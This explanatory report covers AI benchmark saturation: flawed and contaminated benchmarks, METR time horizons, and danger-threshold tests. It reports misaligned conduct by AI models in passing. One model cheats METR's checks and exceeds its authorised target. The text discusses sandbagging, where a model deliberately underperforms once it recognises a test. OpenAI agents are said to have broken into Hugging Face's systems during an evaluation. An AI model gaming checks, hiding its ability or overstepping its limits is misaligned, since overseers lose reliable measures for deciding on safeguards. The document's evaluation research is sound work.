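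By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. This count depends on the decision to divide by the square root of n in the first step, rather than by n as is standard in statistics. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Dividing by n in the example above gives an index of about 0.05, which counts as low. When they divided by n across all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation class out of five, although the ranking stayed much the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

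The researchers also tested which features slow saturation.

| Feature | What they found |
|---|---|
| Keeping the test questions private | No meaningful difference, though only 8 of the 60 were private |
| Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No meaningful difference |
| Avoiding tasks built from a template | No significant difference |
| Covering several languages | Less saturation, largely explained by age: 33 months on average, against 49 for English-only benchmarks |
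| Having experts write the tasks | Less saturation at comparable ages |
| Including more tasks | Less saturation |
| Being newer | Less saturation: 43% of those under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old |

The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors in the analysis of all the features together. A benchmark's citation count made no significant difference after controlling for age.

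The result for the number of tasks follows partly from how the index is calculated. A larger n reduces the estimated noise, so the same gap between models produces a lower index. The result is still useful to benchmark designers, since more tasks make small differences easier to see, but it does not mean that models take longer to master a large benchmark.

The index also measures only how tightly the scores cluster, so five models that all scored 3% would get a high value even though the benchmark would have plenty of room left.

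### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 began with 50 problems, two of which Epoch published as samples. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that most leading models had solved none of the other 48, and that the best, o4-mini, had solved three (6.3%). Later that year GPT-5 Pro took the record by a single problem, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described as not statistically significant. The record rose from 19% to 31% in January 2026, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the next record. The table's first score on the corrected problems comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the second from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

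| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Later in 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 88% in three months reflects both better models and a corrected test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After human review, the figure was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI found that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

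If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had rejected correct answers, the highest possible original score would have been 31 out of 50, or 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three fifths of that. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much of the models' progress the errors could have hidden.

The errors may also have distorted a forecast. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. The later audit found no error in about 58% of the problems. Some problems that looked too hard for AI probably contained errors, although the two groups of problems may differ and the close match in percentages may be a coincidence.

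GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. A much stronger model could gain only one more problem, so Tier 4 couldn't measure how much stronger it was. The benchmark can still separate Astra from weaker models, and it is not saturated by the 2026 study's definition. The five models with a score in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%. Those scores give an index value of about 0.18, which counts as low.

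Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a harder benchmark, based on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had yet answered. According to the abstract of Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model must prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This removes the need for an answer key, although someone could still translate a conjecture into Lean wrongly. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%.

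The same model therefore scored 97.6% on one set of mathematics problems and 3% on another within weeks. Neither percentage describes its mathematical ability unless the difficulty of the problems is also known. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the new benchmark's 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. None of the models it had tested had training data recent enough to include those solutions, but future models may be trained on them.

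### SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks in the original SWE-bench of 2023 were impossible to pass, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. It published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch later estimated that 5–10% of these were still faulty.

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

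- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a working solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things that the task had not asked for. One described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

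These percentages apply only to the 138 tasks that were hard for o3. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty, well above Epoch's estimate.

If no correct solution could pass those 82 tasks, the real ceiling was 83.6%, and the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% meant going from 90% to 97% of the passable tasks. In the logistic model, that is a gain of about 1.2 units of ability, compared with 0.35 if the ceiling were 100%. On this reading, the benchmark's ceiling caused much of the apparent slowdown.

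However, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Part of the rise in scores may therefore have come from memorization.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

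The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

The score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many faults. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, and for 9.4% their main complaint was that the tests were too lax, which lets incomplete solutions pass. If the other 24.7% had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above about 75%. Models must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the hidden tests required or by remembering the original repair.

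### High scores that overstate ability

A reading at the top of a scale normally gives a lower bound on the true value. A high benchmark score may not give a lower bound on a model's ability if the questions were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination is hard to avoid when the questions come from public websites, because developers collect training data from the same places.

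Both errors may have affected ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models' training data covered the older weaknesses in the benchmark, so it built a second version using only weaknesses from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
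| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Both models did far worse on the newer version of the benchmark. Harder tasks may explain some of the drop, since nobody has shown that the two versions are equally difficult, but exposure to the older weaknesses is a plausible cause of the rest. The older version may therefore have overstated what both models could do. It may also have hidden how much Astra had improved, since Astra succeeded about 1.3 times as often as its predecessor on the older version and seven times as often on the newer one.

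Keeping some problems secret from a developer allows a more direct check of whether access inflates its models' scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what an advantage from access would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch did not consider either difference statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that access inflated the scores. But a test on so few problems could miss a moderate effect.

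A model can also gain from a shortcut without having memorised anything. No model had solved one Tier 4 problem until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* attributes this to its web search. Finding and adapting an old result is a research skill, but it isn't the same as working out the answer. Some answers may also be easy to guess. A person who had written problems for the benchmark said in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess.

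Developers can also tune a model for a particular type of task without training it on the actual questions. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated work on a fixed target gradually narrows the gaps between the leading models' scores, which would explain why keeping questions secret did not prevent saturation in their sample. They found that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, but their data do not establish the cause.

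Even a legitimate pass on a coding benchmark may overstate how useful the code is. The research organisation METR asked four people who maintain projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review code that AI models had written for it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would reject many of the changes that had passed the tests. The reviews covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in three of its 12 projects. Automatic tests check whether code works in the cases someone thought to test, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

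### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that progress remains visible after one of them fills up. It uses the same logistic curve as item response theory, with one addition:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models. If it is steep, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

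Epoch builds the index in four steps:

1. It collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The table has gaps, because no model has taken every test.
2. It gives each model an unknown capability, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty and slope.
3. A computer looks for the set of values that comes closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.
4. Epoch chooses a zero and a unit for the scale, since the scores don't determine them. On the current scale GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150.

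The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, suppose both slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and Model B scores 95%, so B is about three units above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and Model C scores 73%, so C is about two units above B and five above A. On the easy benchmark, C would have scored above 99%, and nobody could have measured its lead over B reliably.

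According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The overall score hides differences between mathematics and software, which have separate indices. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Like moment magnitude, the index has no maximum, but it still depends on benchmarks that the best models haven't fully solved. On a 41-problem benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 20 problems solved to 21 raises the estimated capability by 0.1 units, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.7. One lucky answer or faulty task therefore matters about seven times as much near the ceiling. If a model solves all 41, the benchmark gives only a lower limit on its capability, and other tests are needed to estimate how far above that limit it is.

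A much harder new benchmark does not solve this problem immediately. Astra solved two of the 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős, which puts it at the flat bottom of the curve, where solving one more would raise its estimate by 0.4 units. When the best models have almost finished one benchmark and barely begun another, the index has little data on how large the gap between the two is. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

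If the leading models have memorised parts of several benchmarks, the calculation counts their contaminated scores as capability, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Epoch can reduce this risk by including new or secret tasks, but difficult tasks that a program can mark reliably are becoming harder to find. METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task would take a skilled person.

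## AI time horizons and danger tests at the limit of their tasks

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The scale has no maximum, but by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the measurement had reached a ceiling. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, have reached a similar ceiling. This second ceiling matters more, because AI developers cite a model's failures on these tests to argue that it is safe to release.

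### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to express test results in human terms. METR hires programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, and uses an average of the successful times as each task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

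chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

A computer finds the horizon and slope that best fit the data. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two horizons imply a slope of about 0.4, which gives the other values in this table.

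| Length of task for a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

Success falls so gradually that METR needs tasks much longer than the horizon to see where the curve goes.

### How the longest tasks ran out

Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of five lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. If the slope is fixed at 1, the best-fitting horizon makes the expected number of successes equal the actual number.

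| Tasks solved, out of 50 | Best-fitting horizon |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4 hours |
| 40 | 15 hours |
| 41 | 17 hours |
| 45 | 30 hours |
| 48 | 62 hours |
| 49 | 104 hours |
| 50 | No finite value |

The 41st success adds about two hours to the estimate, and the 49th adds 42 hours. If the model solves all 50 tasks, a longer horizon always fits the results better than a shorter one, so the results set no upper limit on the horizon.

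Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The time-horizon estimates became less certain as models reached those tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
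| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is less than half the time-horizon estimate, and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the test gave little evidence of what it could not do. The model was clearly better than earlier ones, but the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical accident.

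METR disclosed the ceiling. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure was a lower bound, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's true horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was harder to measure because it cheated, meaning that it satisfied the automatic check without doing the task as intended. In June 2026 METR put its horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a success rather than a failure raises the horizon, and with so few long tasks, a handful of disputed attempts can change the result greatly. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest,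 or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

The cheating may reflect a wider tendency in that model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards on difficult or impossible tasks, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

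Other researchers have also run out of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers work that a model does without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the logistic curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough estimate, which therefore depends on the results they assumed for tasks that no model had attempted.

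### The limits that METR lists

In January 2026 one of the main authors of the original paper published a list of limitations through METR. Several of them concern what the number means:

- A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for five hours. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.
- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.
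- Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade. METR's tasks are of this kind, so the results may overstate performance on ordinary work.
- A 50% horizon says little about work that needs near-certainty. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. If faulty tasks held every score to 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

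The human times are also uncertain. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting those attempts as censored values, as survival analysis does, would raise the estimated task lengths. But the testers lack the background knowledge of an employee who does similar work every day, which makes METR's times too long. It isn't clear which error is larger.

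For most of the longest tasks, human completion times are estimated rather than measured. A consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The author still stands by the long-run trend. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so twofold errors in individual task lengths have little effect on the doubling rate. He is less confident in the exact horizon of any one model, and could not say whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

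Changing the tasks changes the measured rate of progress somewhat. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the original suite with those from a larger one introduced in January 2026. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. An analyst who combined old and new results without recalculating would mistake some of the effect of the new tasks for faster progress.

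### How much rests on a few tasks

The Decoder also cites a critique by Shashwat Goel, who found that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours. The best models of 2025 had horizons in that range, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's estimated horizon. Developers could also raise their models' scores on those tasks without trying to, since the task descriptions were public and many of the tasks covered skills that developers were already training.

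Goel also questioned the logistic curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

METR staff replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the choice of curve, because any method that finds the middle of the range between near-certain success and near-certain failure gives much the same result. Someone who reran METR's published analysis without the shortest tasks found that success still fell with task length at nearly the same rate, but with much more scatter. These replies support the trend over several years more strongly than they support a comparison between two models released a month apart.

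Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the suite had not really reached its limit, since it could still measure much longer horizons at 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, where Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, well within the range of the tasks. However, METR fits one curve per model, so the 80% figure also depends on the results on the longest tasks. The success rate that matters also depends on the use. A company that wants to hand its payroll to an AI needs far more than 50%, but an attacker who can try again may not.

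### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new task suite that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

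Extending a suite this way is expensive. If two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, not counting failed attempts. At $150 an hour, that is $480,000. Better models may also be released before the work is finished.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still improve a lot on these tasks, but their scores depend on human opinion.

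Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", has no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. A contestant can usually find a little more speed, so this test should take longer to saturate than a pass-or-fail one.

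The time horizon can also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human testers are a small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with records of real work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

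OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for its agents on real research tasks. The last two rows below come from drawing a logistic curve through the two rates for each month, so they are rough, especially at 80%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
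| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed. That supports Naam's complaint about reliability, but it doesn't show that progress had stopped. The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

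Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led Epoch's capabilities index. A model can therefore exceed what METR's suite can measure and still be less useful at work than its time horizon suggests.

### Tests that rule out a danger

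Developers use a different kind of test, called a rule-out test, to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. They choose a task that a dangerous model should be able to do, and if the model fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, they can no longer rule that ability out, but they still don't know how dangerous the model is, because causing real harm may require many other things.

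Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous in some way, and a dangerous model passes the test 99% of the time. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a failure cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.1%, and a pass raises it to 69%. Once 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance only to 11%. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models would fail.

A failure is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. METR tries different tools on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards that the model had enough computing budget to finish. But a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

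In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes the system card (the safety report published with a model), where OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi worries that this could affect the biological tests, where results on the easier set fell slightly. A small fall is weak evidence of sandbagging, but a failure is harder to trust when the model can tell it is being tested.

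### The 32-step network range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model completed the attack until April 2026. Before then, the institute could say that the full attack was beyond the models it had tested, at least under its test conditions.

A long chain of steps can hide a model's progress until late. If the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing them all is its chance of completing a single step, raised to the power of 32.

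| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the table shows why a model can go from almost never completing an attack to completing it half the time after a modest gain in reliability. Counting the steps a model reaches gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks, which would have changed little as reliability rose from 80% to 90%.

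In April a model completed all 32 steps for the first time, so the range no longer gives an upper limit on ability. A completed run is an off-scale reading, and testers cannot tell from it whether the model could have managed 50 steps. They can still compare models by how often they finish, but they will need a harder network once most attempts succeed.

A model that completes the range might still fail to break into a well-defended company, where staff may notice the intruder and shut it out. Better evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. But one break-in is not enough to estimate how often the agents would succeed against other companies.

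### Models that developers could not rule out

Developers link safeguards to levels of capability, so a saturated test can directly affect a decision about safeguards. OpenAI's two levels are High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could create new ones. Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

When tests could no longer rule out a danger level, both companies have sometimes assumed that a model had reached it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It had not shown that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it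 named Astra its first model at that level. This approach resembles Japan's practice of assuming a maximum earthquake magnitude when the rapid estimate looks too low.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The system card rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first publicly released OpenAI model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has the same cybersecurity and biological ratings but is below High for self-improvement.

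A saturated test is more likely to lead to underestimation when the developer replaces it with weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the research tests that Anthropic had used to rule out ASL-4 for earlier models. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, and Anthropic did not assign ASL-4. They may well have been right, since they used the model every day. But they worked for Anthropic, and outsiders can check a failed test more easily than an opinion.

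METR's later investigation at Anthropic shows how unreliable such opinions can be. In informal polls in October 2026, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. After studying internal data from August to October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with wide uncertainty.

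That study used an index built from easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the improvement. It also shows that a public estimate can be low without saturation. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, but METR calculated 1.9 with the company's index because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help competitors.

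### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that passes biology tests may still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (a different Hong from the Epoch researcher) tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They compared 153 novices, some with access to mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

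If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages mean four people and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, so the trial does not rule out a near-doubling of the success rate. The tasks were also so hard that over 90% of each group failed, and a count of full completions cannot show whether AI helped people get further before they failed.

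Still, the trial is good evidence against a large effect. If the models had enabled even a quarter of the novices to finish, the result would have been obvious. The models dated from about when Anthropic introduced its precautionary safeguards for Opus 4, so those safeguards probably came before AI could make much difference to a typical beginner. The result is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can already do the practical work and might need help only with planning.

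It also says little about newer models, such as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month the trial appeared.

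## How far the comparison between disasters and AI measurement holds

The earthquakes and the reactor accident suggest an argument about AI with three premises:

1. AI models can do more than the common tests can measure.
2. People read the top of those tests as if it were the models' real ability.
3. Important decisions depend on those readings.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI tests and earthquake scales or dosimeters, so the one here combines those cases with separate research on AI testing. The conclusion that companies and governments will respond too late to dangerous models also depends on a fourth assumption, that no other evidence corrects an early underestimate in time. In 2011, offshore buoys did correct one, but too late for many people.

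### Tests that have run out

The first premise is true of some well-known tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that differences this small could be random noise. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI found the publicly described tests of biological danger "essentially entirely saturated". This summary is second-hand, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 decision that it could no longer rule out such a danger.

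On other tests, models are still far from the maximum score. The leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers subjects from chemistry to law, rose from 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 to 44.7% in spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra has solved only 3% of FrontierMath Erdős. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) had one scale that worked within three minutes, but anyone following AI can look at many tests with different ceilings. Having many tests helps less in judging danger, because a low score in research mathematics is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

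Besides a score, a saturated test also produces transcripts, which record what a model did during each task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how to use them to estimate a new model's ability. Researchers collect transcripts on the saturated benchmark from reference models whose ability they already have an estimate for, then compare the new model's transcripts with those. Two models might both solve every task, for example, but one might go straight to the answer while the other makes and corrects dozens of mistakes.

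This resembles how JMA later calculated a magnitude of 8.8 from recordings it already had. But the newest model will often be better than all the reference models, so the estimate has to extend beyond the range anyone can check. The radio estimates of the 2003 solar flare had the same weakness.

### How "at least" gets lost

The second premise is easiest to test with METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* retained that wording and the confidence interval. It also reported METR's view that its tasks could still show whether a model was much more capable than the public models, but not how much more capable.

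Other writers left out that the figure was a lower bound. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from the same month, said the model had completed some tasks that would take skilled people "roughly 16 hours". It repeated METR's caution that such measurements are noisy, but a reader would expect noise to make a number too high as often as too low. Marcus wrote that the length of task was "up to sixteen hours now". He meant that it had risen to 16 hours, so he did not make the same mistake as Bryukhanov did with "up to 1000". He also discussed the suite's ceiling later in the article.

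Both writers can be partly defended, because METR's 95% interval began at 8.5 hours. The true horizon could have been below 16 hours, so "at least" was a weaker guarantee than it would be for a dosimeter reading at the top of its scale.

The missing words did not make people complacent either. Marcus was writing to calm readers who had panicked at METR's chart, and he mentions a forecaster who worried that Mythos had "broken" it. The 3.6 roentgens per hour reported at Chernobyl had seemed reassuringly low, but the 16 hours on METR's chart was a record. A capped reading can cause alarm if it is higher than anything people have seen before.

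A series of readings near the ceiling is more likely to reassure people, because it looks as if progress has stopped. The personal blog post *embrace the logs* shows scores flattening on GPQA and SWE-bench Verified and remarks that the best models are "at the ceiling", but still concludes that AI progress itself has slowed from exponential to logarithmic. The post also says that two models score above 100% on GPQA, which is impossible. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tasks explain at least part of the flattening.

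These examples show that commentators make the mistake, but commentators do not decide when to release a model. Clear cases of officials or developers making the same mistake are harder to find.

AI evaluators also usually know where their tests' ceilings are, which helps. Gorbachenko knew his dosimeter's ceiling at Chernobyl, but that was not enough because officials in Moscow could not check the instrument. METR puts its warning about values above 16 hours on its public chart, where any reader who doubts a newspaper's figure can find it.

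### Decisions that depend on a test

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the benchmark score "a governance instrument", because companies cite it in regulatory filings as well as press releases. The EvalEval Coalition warns in a research poster (2026) that regulators often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go out of date. The coalition considers a saturated test with known faults the worst case, because people may wrongly think the test has settled whether a model has some ability.

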